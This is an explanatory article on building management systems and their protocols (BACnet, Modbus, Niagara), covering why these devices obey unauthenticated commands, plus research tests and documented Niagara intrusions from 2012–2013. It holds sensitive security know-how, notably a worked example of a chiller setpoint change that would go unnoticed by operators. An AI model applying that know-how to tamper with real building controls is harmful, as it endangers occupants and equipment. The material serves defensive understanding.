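# Building automation protocols and documented intrusions into building management systems

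## How building control systems work

A building management system (BMS), sometimes called a building automation system (BAS), is the set of computers, controllers and network connections that monitors and operates a building's heating, cooling, ventilation and lighting, and often its door locks and fire alarms. Most modern buildings contain one in some form, according to a 2023 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A BMS is a kind of operational technology (OT), meaning computing that controls physical equipment, as opposed to office and server computing (IT).

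The designers of the early systems expected them to stay isolated. The wires ran inside walls and there were few sockets to plug into, so checking who had sent a command seemed unnecessary. Owners have since connected these systems to office networks, cloud services and, in many cases, the public internet. NIST warned in 2026 that these connections significantly raise the risk of attack. Documented intrusions go back to 2009, and some have cut off the heating in apartment buildings. The same kinds of controller and protocol help cool data center rooms that now hold dense racks of AI servers.

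### Three layers

The bottom layer of a BMS consists of sensors, which measure conditions such as temperature or pressure, and actuators, which move parts such as valves or dampers. The next layer consists of field controllers, small computers that read the sensors and drive the valves, fans and pumps. The top layer consists of supervisory controllers, which are devices or servers that coordinate many field controllers, and the screens on which staff watch and change them. The names and number of layers vary by source. *A Critical Review of Cyber-Physical Security for Building Automation Systems* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2022) uses the European standard's terms of field, automation and management level, while *The Layers of Modern Building Automation System Architecture* (Niazi, 2020) counts four layers by splitting the top one in two.

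The layers do different work. A controller low in the hierarchy usually has one job, which is to hold one setpoint, the target value for something like the temperature of the air leaving a cooling coil. Supervisory control, as ASHRAE's *Supervisory Control Strategies and Optimization* describes it, chooses the setpoints and decides which machines should run. (ASHRAE is the American society of heating and cooling engineers, and its handbooks and guidelines shape much of the industry.)

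Field controllers have their own processors and can run independently, according to *Intelligent Building Systems* (Brooks, Coole and Haskell-Dowland, 2020). Fans and pumps need not stop if the operator's screen goes dark. According to the Whole Building Design Guide, an operator at the BMS workstation can query and control any controller on the network. An intruder who takes over that workstation can do the same.

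### A chiller plant on a hot afternoon

A chiller plant uses chillers, pumps and cooling towers to cool a building. Pumps send cold water to coils, where it absorbs heat from the building's air. The cold water is typically about 45°F (7°C), according to the trade magazine ACHR News. The chiller, a large refrigeration machine, moves the heat from the returning water into a separate loop of condenser water, which carries it to a cooling tower that releases it outdoors.

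Suppose a plant has two chillers of 500 tons each (a ton of cooling is about 3.5 kilowatts) and only one is running. As the afternoon gets hot, the rooms warm up, and controllers near them open dampers to let in more cool air. This lowers the pressure in the main duct, so the fan speeds up. More air then passes over the cooling coil, so another controller opens the coil's water valve, and more heat reaches the chilled water. The chiller works harder to hold its setpoint until, at some load, it no longer can. The water it supplies begins to warm, and a sensor in the supply pipe reports the rise to the plant controller.

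What the controller does next depends on its programming. ASHRAE (2021) published a model sequence in an addendum to its Guideline 36, a collection of standard control logic. The controller estimates the load from the flow of water and its temperatures in degrees Fahrenheit:

required cooling in tons = flow in gallons per minute × (return temperature − supply setpoint) ÷ 24

The controller of a chilled-water plant estimates the cooling load from the water's flow rate and the difference between its return temperature and the supply setpoint. At 960 gallons per minute, with water returning at 57°F and a setpoint of 45°F, the estimated load is 480 tons, or 96% of one chiller's capacity. If the second chiller is a constant-speed centrifugal machine, the controller starts it once the load has stayed above 90% for 15 minutes and is not falling fast. The controller also starts another chiller, regardless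 of the estimate, if the supply water stays 2°F above its setpoint for 15 minutes. This failsafe covers errors in the estimate, such as those caused by a broken flow meter.

To start an idle chiller while another is running, the controller may first limit the running chiller's output for up to five minutes. It then starts another condenser pump, slowly opens the valve that admits water to the idle chiller, and switches the chiller on only when the valve is fully open. The valve opens slowly because a sudden change in flow can trip the chiller that is still carrying the load.

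ASHRAE requires the temperature sensors behind these decisions to have their own wires to the plant controller, so an intruder on the network cannot alter those readings on the way. The signals that start a chiller and set its target temperature are less protected, because they may travel by wire or over the network. Both of the tests above compare the water temperature with the setpoint, so if somebody raises the setpoint, warm water counts as normal and the second chiller stays off. Data centers vary this arrangement, but they rely on the same loop.

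### Three protocols and a platform

Controllers from different makers need a common protocol, a set of rules for exchanging readings and commands. BACnet is an open protocol that ASHRAE developed for buildings, and Li and colleagues rate it the most popular one in commercial buildings. It serves the top and middle layers, linking operator workstations with controllers.

Modbus is an older and simpler protocol from industrial control, common in factories. In buildings, it is common on chillers, pumps and electricity meters, and it is used in the middle and bottom layers.

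KNX is a standardized protocol for lighting, blinds and room heating, most common in European offices, hotels and homes. Like Modbus, it is used in the middle and bottom layers. Its devices may be inside ordinary light switches.

Many offices, hospitals and campuses use Niagara, a software platform made by the American company Tridium, to connect equipment from different makers. It works at the top layer, where it translates between protocols such as BACnet and Modbus and gives staff one set of screens.

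### Owners, integrators and vendors

A BMS usually involves three kinds of company. The vendor makes the controllers and software. The integrator is the contractor that installs, connects and often maintains them. The owner pays for the system but may not operate it. *Adopting a security-minded approach to building automation and control systems (BACS)* (2023), guidance from the UK's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA), describes facilities managers who work for the owner, the occupier or an outside contractor, and shared buildings where the landlord is responsible for some systems and the tenants for others.

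Integrators want remote access because they look after many buildings, and many faults call for someone to read a few temperatures and adjust a setting. A technician who can log in from a desk saves the customer a visit and a day's wait. Manufacturers also want a connection, since performance data can reveal a failing part before it breaks, and some customers now pay for equipment by use. Each arrangement is reasonable, but together they leave an owner with several outside parties who can reach the building's controls, and often with no list of them.

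Logins are a weak point. Kroll's *OT Security Lessons from the Trenches* (2025) reports that vendor access often lacks a strong password policy. Kroll sells security assessments, so it has an interest in reporting problems, but Li and colleagues, academic and industrial researchers, make the related observation that vendors, clients and field engineers often share the same credentials. The owner then cannot tell whose login an intruder used, and cannot shut out one former contractor without changing the password for everyone.

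NIST estimates that OT equipment lasts 10 to 15 years, and sometimes longer, compared with three to five for office computing. Owners have little reason to replace a controller that still runs the boilers. Replacing one requires an outage, which staff must often schedule days or weeks ahead, followed by testing. Both the vendor and the customer must also test software updates. Some vendors withdraw support if the customer installs another company's security product, and many old devices lack the memory to run one. NPSA notes that owners sometimes keep obsolete systems going with second-hand parts of unknown origin. As a result, a controller's security largely remains what was considered adequate when it was installed.

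In February 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) said that secure versions of industrial protocols had been available for over two decades but that many operators still used the insecure ones, MeriTalk reported. Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* lists cost and the fear of outages among the reasons. As a compromise, some operators place a gateway in front of old equipment to check and protect the traffic, but this helps only on the part of the network the gateway covers.

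Control engineers, not IT staff, typically manage control networks. They know the plant but may never have had to think about intruders, whereas IT staff may not know what happens when a chiller controller restarts at noon in July. Brooks and colleagues surveyed members of security and building owners' associations and found that 15% of respondents were responsible for a BMS, with a higher share among building owners and operators (36%) than among security professionals (10%). These percentages are rough, because only 331 of the 13,803 people approached replied, and most were American. More tellingly, three quarters of respondents claimed to know how these systems fit together, yet on average they rated 23 different weaknesses as almost equally serious, which suggests that few could tell serious weaknesses from minor ones.

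Security rules written for IT are hard to apply to building control systems. At a 2024 workshop recorded in the National Academies' *The Gates Are Open* (2024), Joe Bush of the US Army Corps of Engineers described the US Defense Department's attempt to apply an IT security framework to its buildings. The framework called for 14-character passwords, but a thermostat takes a four-character PIN. Bush's team rewrote the requirements so that the designer of a low-risk building system had to address about 150 items instead of 900. The other 750 or so were left to policy, which Bush thought was the challenge still ahead.

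### Authentication, authorization and encryption

Authentication checks that a user or device is who it claims to be, authorization determines what it may do, and encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended recipient can read it. A system can have one of these without the others, although people often use "secure" to cover all three.

A door with a badge reader, one of NIST's examples, shows the difference between authentication and authorization. The reader passes the badge's data to a door controller, which authenticates the badge by verifying the credential. A server that stores each person's privileges handles authorization by determining whether the holder of a valid badge may open this door at this hour.

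Without authentication, an attacker who can reach a device can pose as its legitimate controller and send it commands. CISA's warning concerned this weakness and the lack of any check that a message arrived unaltered, which lets an attacker change a genuine command in transit. Without authorization, any valid login has the same powers as the administrator's, so a stolen password meant for reading temperatures could also be used to change them. Without encryption, an eavesdropper on the network can learn which devices exist, when people come and go, and sometimes the passwords, which KNX in its original form sends as readable text.

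Li and colleagues conclude that all the major building protocols were designed without strong authentication and encryption. As a result, a BACnet or Modbus device will generally act on a well-formed command from anyone who can reach it. For equipment such as a chiller, encryption probably matters less than authentication, because an encrypted connection can still carry commands from an unauthorized sender. Newer variants such as BACnet Secure Connect add the missing authentication, but only in buildings whose owners have installed them.

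### Four effects of an intrusion

An intruder who gets into a BMS can do quite different kinds of harm, and reports of "hacked" buildings often blur them.

An intruder can change how the equipment operates by altering a setpoint, stopping a pump or unlocking a door. NPSA gives the example of a hacker who raises the temperature in a refrigerated store until the stock spoils. The damage depends on the equipment and on how soon somebody notices.

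Loss of view means that operators can no longer see the true condition of the equipment, because their screens have failed or show false values. The equipment may keep running normally. Staff have to walk to the machines to read the gauges, and may switch to manual operation, running equipment by hand or from its local panel. An office with a caretaker on site can tolerate this much more easily than a company that monitors forty buildings from one room.

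In a lockout, the owner can no longer command or reconfigure the system. NPSA gives the example of an employee who changes the start-up password and leaves, so that after the next power cut nobody can get into the control workstation. Unlike in a loss of view, the owner may still see exactly what is happening but be unable to change it. A lockout can also last much longer than a loss of view, because the owner may have to replace the devices.

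Finally, attackers can use the system to reach something else, such as the company's office network or its payment records, while the building itself may show no sign of trouble. The usual example is Target, the American retailer, whose network attackers entered in 2013 with credentials stolen from a refrigeration and air-conditioning contractor. Kroll files the case under attacks on HVAC (heating, ventilation and air conditioning) systems, and Li and colleagues list it among attacks on buildings, but neither describes any interference with the stores' cooling. Because the attackers relied on the contractor's login, the case is better evidence about outside contractors than about building controls.

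These effects can also occur together. NPSA warns in particular of an attack that feeds false sensor data to a controller while keeping staff from the workstation that would show the result.

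## Why BACnet and Modbus devices obey anyone on the network

In their basic form, BACnet and Modbus messages specify an action and the device that should carry it out, but contain no proof of who sent them.

### How BACnet works

A BACnet device presents its data as a list of objects. An object can represent a physical thing, such as a temperature sensor or a fan, or something that exists only in software, such as a schedule. Each object has properties, including a name, a unit and a present value. A chilled-water setpoint might be an object named "CHW supply setpoint" with a present value of 7 and a unit of degrees Celsius. *Enhancing Attack Detection Capabilities in BACnet/IP Networks Using Machine-Learning Models* (Manzella and Hastings, 2026) counts 60 standard types of object and 46 services, which are the actions one device can request of another.

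A BACnet device finds its neighbours by broadcasting a message called Who-Is. Other devices answer with an I-Am message containing their identification number. A technician's laptop can then request each device's list of objects and read their names and values. This gives the technician an inventory of an undocumented building within minutes, regardless of who made the equipment. That is much of BACnet's appeal, but an intruder can compile the same inventory in the same way.

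A read request names an object and a property, and the device returns the value. A write request also contains a new value, which the device stores. The same write service can change a room temperature, stop a fan or alter a chiller's setpoint.

Several programs may control the same fan. A schedule starts it at 7 a.m., an energy-saving routine stops it at noon, and the smoke-control system may need it to run regardless. BACnet settles such conflicts with 16 numbered slots, with slot 1 having the highest priority. All output objects have these slots, and manufacturers can add them to some others. Each write request goes into the slot it specifies, or into slot 16 if it specifies none, and the object takes the value from the highest-priority slot that is not empty. The standard reserves slots 1 and 2 for life safety, 5 for critical equipment and 8 for an operator's manual commands. When the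 smoke-control system clears its slot, the fan goes back to the value in the next filled slot.

The scheme ranks commands regardless of who sends them. The sender chooses the slot number, so nothing in the basic protocol prevents a thermostat from writing at life-safety priority. A command also stays in its slot until some device clears it, even after the sender disconnects. This can also happen by accident, as when a technician forgets to release a manual override and a fan runs all winter. The BACnet committee lists a December 2014 amendment for recording the source of a value, but that record does not prove where the value came from.

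Most BACnet devices have used a serial link called MS/TP, in which controllers take turns transmitting on a shared pair of wires. To send a command, somebody has to connect to those wires or take over a device already on them. In 1999 the committee defined BACnet/IP, which carries the same messages over ordinary computer networks. ASHRAE's *Managed BACnet Guidance* (2025) describes how some campuses then connected a few devices to their existing networks to make remote monitoring easier, and accidentally exposed some of them to the internet. Routers join the two kinds of network, so a request from an office computer can reach a serial controller in a ceiling. As a result, far more people could send commands to these devices. ASHRAE gives the example of curious students who might unintentionally disrupt their university's building controls while looking for networked devices.

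### How Modbus works

Modbus, which the American company Modicon published in 1979 for its industrial controllers, is simpler. A device keeps its data in numbered registers, each holding a whole number from 0 to 65,535. One register in a chiller might hold the water setpoint in tenths of a degree, so that 70 means 7.0 °C. The device doesn't store the meaning or units of a register, so anyone reading it has to look them up in the manufacturer's manual. On/off values have their own numbered list.

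A Modbus request contains the address of the target device, a code for the action (such as reading or writing registers), the register number and, for a write, the new value. On serial lines it also contains a checksum, which detects errors caused by electrical noise. It has no field for the sender's identity. This made sense on the original serial line, where only one device, the master, could make requests, so every request had to come from it. On an IP network any computer can make requests, and the receiving device still treats them all as genuine.

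Li and colleagues note that Modbus has no cryptographic protection when it runs over Ethernet. In a laboratory test they cite, Chen and colleagues (2015) inserted themselves between two Modbus devices, a position from which an attacker can read and alter the traffic. In 2018 the Modbus Organization published a secure version that uses certificates, but it works only if the devices at both ends support it.

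### Changing a setpoint from 7 °C to 12 °C

Suppose a plant controller stores its chilled-water setpoint in a BACnet object, and a request arrives to change the present value from 7 to 12.

The controller checks that a message is complete and correctly formatted, but not whether it came from the operator's workstation, a contractor's laptop or a hijacked security camera. The packet includes a network address so the controller can reply, but the basic protocol does not require the controller to check that address against a list of permitted ones. Some manufacturers have added such lists themselves, as ASHRAE (2024) notes in an amendment to the standard.

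Next the controller looks up the object and the property. If either does not exist, or if the property is read-only, it returns an error. It does not check whether the sender is allowed to change the setpoint, so any sender can write to a writable property.

The controller then checks the value. It rejects text where a number is required, and may reject a number outside the limits the manufacturer or integrator has set. Those limits would probably allow 12 °C, since many plants deliberately supply warmer water in mild weather to save energy. The controller does not check whether the change makes sense on a hot afternoon.

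If the setpoint has priority slots, the controller puts the new value, 12, in the slot that the request specifies. That value takes effect unless a higher-priority slot already contains the 7. The controller does not check whether the sender is allowed to use the slot it requested.

Finally, the controller sends an acknowledgment. It never checks whether somebody altered the message in transit, or recorded a genuine request and sent it again months later.

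In the plant described earlier, with its two 500-ton chillers, the estimated load before the change was 96% of one chiller's capacity. With the setpoint at 12 °C (53.6°F) and the same flow and return temperature, the estimate falls to 960 × (57 − 53.6) ÷ 24 = 136 tons, or 27%. The controller, which was about to start the second chiller, now leaves it off. The running chiller cuts its output until the water has warmed to 12 °C. The return water then warms too and the estimate rises again, but the supply stays at 12 °C. The operator's screen shows water at 12 °C, a setpoint of 12 °C and no fault, so nobody will notice the problem unless they remember that the setpoint should be 7 °C.

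A chiller that receives the same change over Modbus checks less. It verifies the address and the checksum, and confirms that it supports the action and has a register with that number. Modbus's "illegal data value" error concerns only the structure of the request. The protocol doesn't define what a register means, so only the chiller's own program can reject an absurd temperature. Modbus also has no priorities, so each write replaces the one before it. A supervisory controller that rewrites the 7 every minute would soon undo the change, but one that writes only when its own target changes would leave it in place.

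### The security clause that few manufacturers implemented

ASHRAE set up the BACnet committee in 1987 and published the standard in 1995, when few people expected anyone to attack a heating system. The standard still included an optional network security clause based on DES, a cipher from the 1970s.

By 2006, the committee had been developing a replacement for over four years, according to ACHR News' *Five BACnet Addenda Recommended for Public Review*. Dave Robin, who led the security working group, said that users could scale it up for high security or down for simplicity. Brandstetter and Reisinger describe the design in *(in)security in building automation*, a paper for the 2017 Black Hat security conference. Devices signed or encrypted their messages with shared secret keys. Each message also had a timestamp and a number, so that nobody could record it and use it again. A special router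 could do this for older devices behind it. This would have stopped a stranger from making the change in the setpoint example.

ASHRAE approved the new clause in 2010, but few manufacturers implemented it. ASHRAE's history does not explain why, but it suggests some possible reasons. The demand came from what it calls an "influential minority of building owners", so most customers were presumably not asking for the feature. The scheme was specific to BACnet, so manufacturers could not simply adopt the IT industry's tools and expertise. It also had to work on every kind of BACnet link, including the cheap serial ones, and Li and colleagues observe that field devices typically lack the computing power for full security. Secure controllers were probably also hard to sell, since a secure controller is of little use until the devices it communicates with are secure too.

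On November 18, 2019, the committee removed the clause and approved BACnet Secure Connect (BACnet/SC). Its announcement describes the protocol as built on widely used IT standards, chiefly TLS, which also protects connections to websites. To join the network, a device must hold a digital certificate issued for that site. In the setpoint example, the stranger's laptop could not connect to send the request.

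Having a certificate did not limit what a device could do. According to ASHRAE's 2024 amendment, BACnet/SC did not distinguish between the devices on a secure network, so "they all have equal authority". An intruder who took over one thermostat could therefore raise the plant's setpoint. The amendment ties each device's identification number to its certificate and adds authorization, so a receiving device can refuse a command that the sender lacks permission to give. ASHRAE's example is a hijacked VAV box, which regulates airflow into a room. It could still send false readings to its air-handling unit, but it could no longer issue commands elsewhere as if it were the workstation.

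Some gaps remain. Messages normally pass through a central hub, which decrypts them before forwarding them, so an intruder who controls the hub can read or alter them. ASHRAE suggests direct connections between devices for critical operations. If an older hub relays a message, the proof of identity may get lost, and the receiving device must then handle an unidentified request. In August 2025, 30 years after the first edition of BACnet, ASHRAE's guide still showed no approved standard method for configuring the new permissions across different manufacturers' products.

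### Why owners seldom retrofit

BACnet/SC runs only on IP networks, so a building full of serial controllers cannot adopt it without replacing them. ASHRAE (2020) described it as fully compatible with all existing BACnet links, so an owner can connect a new secure network to an old one through a router and everything will keep working. But the old controllers behind the router will still carry out any command that reaches them.

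Certificates also create new work for building staff. Someone must issue one to every device, renew it before it expires and replace it when a controller fails. ASHRAE approved a common file format for setting up certificates only in June 2024. If a certificate expires unnoticed, a working controller can drop off the network. An owner who has had many equipment faults and no known intrusions may reasonably see this as a greater risk than an attack.

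A controller installed in 2019 without BACnet/SC could still be running in 2039, since ASHRAE expects some controllers to last 20 years. Good figures on adoption are lacking. Manzella and Hastings state that owners rarely deploy the secure versions. This is plausible, but the paper they cite is from 2015, four years before BACnet/SC existed.

### When an isolated network is enough

People usually defend unauthenticated devices by arguing, reasonably, that outsiders cannot reach them. If the only people who can send a command are already in a locked plant room, they could just as easily switch off the chiller at its panel, and authentication would add cost and new ways to fail. ASHRAE's 2024 amendment recognizes an "externally-secured network" as one of four levels of security. Devices on such a network have no protection of their own and depend on physical barriers or on a VLAN, a separate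 network that administrators create in the settings of shared equipment.

Isolation is enough only if there is no route in from the office network, the guest Wi-Fi or the internet, including through the integrator's support connection. Untrusted people must have no access to a socket or cable. Every device on the network must also be free of intruders, since isolation doesn't stop an attacker who already controls a camera on it. These conditions must hold for as long as the equipment is in use, through every renovation and change of contractor.

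A short serial line in a locked plant room can meet these conditions, but a network that covers a whole office tower usually cannot. Li and colleagues report that Mundt and Wickboldt inspected a real building in 2016 and found open connection points where somebody could have attached a device unnoticed. In *Securing Instrumented Environments over Content-Centric Networking*, Burke, Gasti and colleagues (2012) observed that lighting systems tended to rely on separation, and predicted that this would become harder as the systems came to need the internet for updates, remote access and data collection. They added that VLAN arrangements need expert upkeep and break easily when something changes.

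BACnet/IP devices find each other through broadcasts, which do not normally pass from one IP network to another, so the standard provides for relay devices that forward them. A computer elsewhere can register with a relay and take part as though it were on the local network. This lets a remote workstation connect, but if the relay is exposed to the internet, outsiders can also use it to reach controllers that have no internet connection of their own. An owner who relies on isolation therefore needs to know about every relay. Brandstetter and Reisinger found nearly 2,900 internet-exposed systems that offered this function.

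### What researchers have tested

The 2017 paper by Brandstetter and Reisinger, who worked for the Austrian security company Limes Security, contains attack scenarios and a catalog of ordinary protocol functions that an intruder could misuse, but no measured experiment. For example, a BACnet router can announce that it is temporarily busy, and other routers then hold back their traffic for 30 seconds. An intruder could forge this announcement to interrupt communication. In one scenario, a burglar joins an office building's guest Wi-Fi, which shares a network with the KNX lighting, and reprograms the motion detectors so that the cameras record only darkness.

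They also counted more than 12,000 exposed BACnet/IP devices worldwide using Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Manzella and Hastings cite a Shodan figure of roughly 31,000 in the United States alone in 2026. The two counts do not necessarily show growth, because Shodan's coverage changes over time and its results can include decoys that researchers set up.

*Leveraging Operational Technology and the Internet of Things to Attack Smart Buildings* (dos Santos, Dagrada and Costante, 2019) describes working test malware written by Forescout, a network security company. Its laboratory network connected real devices, including a security camera, a workstation, a door controller, a heating and cooling controller and several smaller items. Forescout found eight flaws in the building equipment, six of them new and two that the manufacturer had already fixed without announcing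 them. The malware entered through the camera, using flaws that another company had published, then moved to the workstation and from there to the door controller. There it could add a new user and badge, letting an unauthorized person open the door, and it survived a restart. The project cost about $12,000 in equipment and effort.

The malware took over devices through faults in their software and a badly configured database on the workstation, without using BACnet commands. The team had bought the workstation second-hand, and its vendor blamed a previous integrator for the database settings. The experiment is therefore evidence of how cheaply an intruder can get into a building network and move around in it, and BACnet/SC would not have fixed those faults. Once inside, however, an intruder might be able to disturb the cooling without exploiting another flaw. The researchers mention changing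 a setpoint as a possible simple final step, but they did not test it.

The attackers were helped by knowing the layout and by the door controller's software, which dated from 2013. They concede that a real building could be harder to attack. Even so, one of their attempts left the controller unusable until they sent it to technical support, which suggests that a clumsy intruder could cause a lockout by accident. Their estimate of how many exposed devices have such flaws is unreliable, because they report 9,103 for all the devices they counted but 10,312 for the cameras alone.

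If devices cannot refuse a false command, owners might still be able to detect it. Manzella and Hastings, at Dakota State University, tested detection on a simulated small commercial building. A central controller managed an air-handling unit, two VAV boxes and a chiller, and a sixth machine acted as the attacker. The simulated temperatures varied with the time of day. The controller read the sensors every 30 seconds during working hours and sent bursts of write requests when the building started up and shut down.

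The researchers trained five detection models on normal traffic only, then tested each on six kinds of attack. The table shows the results for One-Class SVM, the model with the best average. The F1 score combines the two percentages, and a perfect score is 1.

| Attack | Attack packets detected | Alarms that were correct | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flood of read requests | 99.9% or more | 99% | 0.993 |
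| Flood of discovery broadcasts | 99.9% or more | 98% | 0.992 |
| Mapping the network and its devices | 99% | 93% | 0.959 |
| Tampering with settings | 93% | 68% | 0.786 |
| Sudden false sensor value | 95% | 65% | 0.773 |
| Replay of earlier values | 87% | 56% | 0.684 |

Floods of around 100 packets a second are easy to spot on a quiet network. Tampering, such as changing a setpoint from 7 to 12 °C, is harder to spot because it takes only a few write requests of the same kind that the controller sends every morning. About a third of the tampering alarms were false.

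That share would probably be much higher in a real building. The test data contained more attack traffic than normal traffic, but a building may go for years without an attack, so even with a small error rate, most alarms would be false. The researchers also tuned the models on the sudden-value attack, which inflates that score.

In another respect, the test was harder than real detection would be. The researchers removed network addresses from the data because all the malicious packets came from one machine, and the models would have learned its address. In a real building, a write request from an unfamiliar address would be a strong warning, but the address would not reveal an intruder who had taken over the operator's workstation.

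### Has anyone attacked a building through BACnet?

No malicious intrusion carried out through BACnet commands seems to be on the public record. Li and colleagues list six incidents from 2013 to 2021 but describe none of them as an intrusion of this kind. In 2019, dos Santos and colleagues knew of no malware outside the laboratory that targeted building systems on a large scale.

This is weak evidence that it has never happened. The list is short and stops in 2021. A changed setpoint looks like an operator's mistake, and many controllers keep no record of who wrote a value. The BACnet committee added standard audit reporting only in 2018. It has happened with Modbus, since attackers used Modbus commands to cut off the heating in apartment buildings in Lviv, Ukraine, in January 2024.

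## Niagara intrusions in New Jersey (2012) and at Google's Sydney office (2013)

Unlike a basic BACnet or Modbus device, Niagara has a login page, where staff must enter a username and password before they can change a setpoint. In 2012 and 2013, outsiders got past that login in at least three buildings, and in one of them someone changed the temperature.

### One login for a whole building

Niagara translates between protocols, so the same web pages can show a Modbus chiller, BACnet air handlers and door locks that use their own protocol. When an operator enters a new setpoint for the chiller, Niagara sends it as a Modbus request that the chiller will accept.

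Niagara has two main parts, according to *Critical Vulnerabilities Found in Tridium Niagara Framework* by Nozomi Networks, a company that sells monitoring for industrial networks. The station communicates with the devices, processes their data and produces the screens that staff use. The platform is the underlying software that runs and supervises the station. Both run on one machine, often a small Tridium controller called a JACE. Someone who controls the station can change the building's temperatures, while someone who controls the platform controls the whole machine and can use it to attack other computers on the network.

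*Owning a Building* (Rios, 2014), a conference talk by a security researcher who found several of Niagara's flaws with his colleague Terry McCorkle, gave an example of how many functions one such system can connect. In the example, an employee comes in on a Saturday and holds a badge to the door reader. A camera turns toward the door and starts recording, the intruder alarm switches off in that zone, the elevator unlocks the third floor, the air conditioning treats the zone as occupied, and the system turns on the lights over Modbus. The system then adds up the energy used and emails the employee an invoice for $150.

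An administrator's login to a system like this gives access to all the equipment the integrator has connected to it. An intruder with that login does not need to understand BACnet or Modbus, because the software writes the requests and the field controllers accept them as they would from anyone else on the network. Rios told Threatpost that some companies had used Niagara devices for energy, fire, elevators and door access, while others used them mainly for heating and cooling.

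By February 2013 Tridium counted more than 350,000 Niagara installations worldwide and estimated that 88% were in commercial buildings, according to *Tridium NiagaraAX Directory Traversal Vulnerability*, an advisory from ICS-CERT, the US government's emergency team for industrial control systems. The count is rough, since Threatpost found a figure of 245,000 on Tridium's website that May. The Washington Post's *Tridium's Niagara Framework* (2012) reported that the software linked at least 11 million machines and devices in 52 countries.

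Tridium advertised that Niagara users could manage building systems over the internet from an ordinary web browser. Zetter (2013) reported in Wired that the company had told the Washington Post it considered attacks unlikely, because its systems were obscure and hackers did not usually target such systems. That argument became much weaker once anyone could use the search engine Shodan to list buildings that used Niagara, because attackers no longer had to know beforehand which buildings did.

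### The New Jersey air-conditioning company

In January 2012 (Softpedia, *Hackers Breach ICS Network of Air Conditioning Company by Using Backdoor*), someone using the name @ntisec posted messages online about hackers who were targeting industrial control systems, supposedly to draw attention to the systems' weak security. The posts included a list of web addresses, one of which led to the heating and air-conditioning controls of an office building in New Jersey.

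The FBI's Newark division described the New Jersey intrusions in a memo dated July 23, 2012. The memo became public that December, when Public Intelligence, a project that publishes government documents, posted it online. The victim, which the FBI called "US Business 1", was an air-conditioning company. Threatpost, which quoted the memo at length, reported that the company used a Niagara controller for its own office and also installed the system for customers, including banks. An IT contractor told the FBI that the controller was connected directly to the internet, with no firewall.

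The company had set up a password for remote access, but the posts had publicized a web address that bypassed the login page and gave visitors administrator powers. Schneier (2012), in *Hackers Use Backdoor to Break System*, pointed out that secrecy is the only protection for such a backdoor and never lasts. The controller's logs first recorded unauthorized visitors on February 3, and more visits followed in February and March from several internet addresses in the United States and abroad.

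The intruders saw a floor plan of the office, with a label for each room and controls and readings for each office and shop area. Many of the labels were employees' names, according to *Intruders hack industrial heating system using backdoor posted online* (Goodin, 2012), so an intruder could learn who sat where. With administrator access, an intruder could presumably also have changed the temperature in any of those rooms. None of the published accounts of the memo mentions anyone doing so, or using the company's system to reach its customers. Threatpost's opening line, that the intruders gained control of the heating and cooling units, fairly describes their access, but the passages it quotes contain no evidence that they used it.

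The memo is probably genuine, since a spokeswoman for the FBI in Newark told Goodin that it appeared authentic. It is based on one agent's work, which FBI headquarters had not vetted, and nobody has publicly identified the company. However, the central facts came from the controller's logs and from the contractor who maintained it. The company installed these systems for customers, and if it left its own controller open to the internet, it may have left theirs open too, although the accounts do not report that the FBI checked.

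### A state building that got too warm

That same January, staff in a US state government building noticed that the rooms were unusually warm. They found that somebody had changed the settings of the energy management system, which controlled the heating and cooling. They reset them, took the system off the internet and saved the logs.

ICS-CERT had meanwhile noticed information about the building in online posts, identified the building and called the staff. ICS-CERT (2012) then examined the logs and found that an unauthorized user had changed the temperature setpoints through the system's internet-accessible interface, even though remote login required a password. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICS-CERT reports two hacks on building management systems* quotes a passage from a year later in which the agency described what must be the same case and identified the interface as Niagara.

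This is the stronger of the two cases from 2012, though the New Jersey memo got more attention. The intrusion had a mild physical effect, and staff noticed the heat before a government team used the logs to trace it to an intruder. The intruder changed the setpoints on a web page, and Niagara would have passed the new values to the field controllers in whatever protocol they used. If they used BACnet, a malicious command travelled over BACnet in 2012, though the intruder did not need to know the protocol.

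The staff found the change because people in the building felt it. Nothing in ICS-CERT's account suggests that the system raised an alarm, and there was no obvious reason it would have, since an authorized operator could have entered the same values.

### One New Jersey victim or two?

ICS-CERT published an issue of its newsletter, the *Monitor*, on April 4, 2013 (Chemical Facility Security News, *ICS-CERT Publishes Monitor*, 2013). It included an article about two Niagara intrusions, one at the state building and the other at an unnamed manufacturing company in New Jersey. According to the passage quoted in Infosecurity Magazine, the intruders found the company's system with Shodan and then exploited its weak authentication. IPA's *ICS-CERT モニター （2013 年 1 月/2月/3月号） 概要* (2013), a summary by a Japanese government agency, adds that the break-in happened in 2012 and that the system managed a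 building's energy use.

ICS-CERT's case closely resembles the FBI's. Both victims were in New Jersey and ran Niagara, both intrusions occurred in 2012, and Shodan played a part in each. The FBI and ICS-CERT might therefore appear to be describing the same company.

Some details in the accounts do not match. The Security Ledger's *FBI Issued Alert over July Attack on HVAC System* describes the FBI's victim as a company that installs air conditioning for others, which most people would not call a manufacturer. ICS-CERT blamed a flaw in the way Niagara stored passwords, but the intruders in the FBI's account used a web address that needed no password. CSO Online, as quoted by OODA Loop, called the attack on the manufacturer "unreported" in its coverage of the *Monitor*, even though news outlets had covered the FBI memo four months earlier.

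These objections are fairly weak. An air-conditioning company may well make ducts or other parts, and the floor plan in the FBI memo included shop areas as well as offices. A short newsletter item could easily have merged two related flaws, and the CSO reporter may not have made the connection. The two descriptions probably concern one company, but no source links them, so any tally of intrusions should count New Jersey once and mark the second description as uncertain.

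### Alerts and patches, 2012 to 2013

Tridium knew of problems in Niagara long before the public did. A customer who used the software to manage Pentagon facilities found faults during a 2011 audit. Rios and McCorkle reported another flaw on January 30, 2012, according to Peterson's *Tridium Fail*, which criticizes how the company and the government handled the matter. The first logged intrusion in New Jersey came four days after their report.

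ICS-CERT's *Tridium Niagara Vulnerabilities* (2012) acknowledges that early attempts to coordinate with Tridium failed. ICS-CERT was preparing to publish anyway when the company reported that it was working on a fix, and the agency agreed to wait. In early July, Tridium warned its customers privately. The Post published its investigation on July 12, and Tridium issued a public alert the same day. On July 13, ICS-CERT issued an alert about flaws that still had no patch. O'Harrow's *Homeland Security warns of hackers targeting popular Niagara software* (2012), the Post's report on the ICS-CERT alert, describes this sequence.

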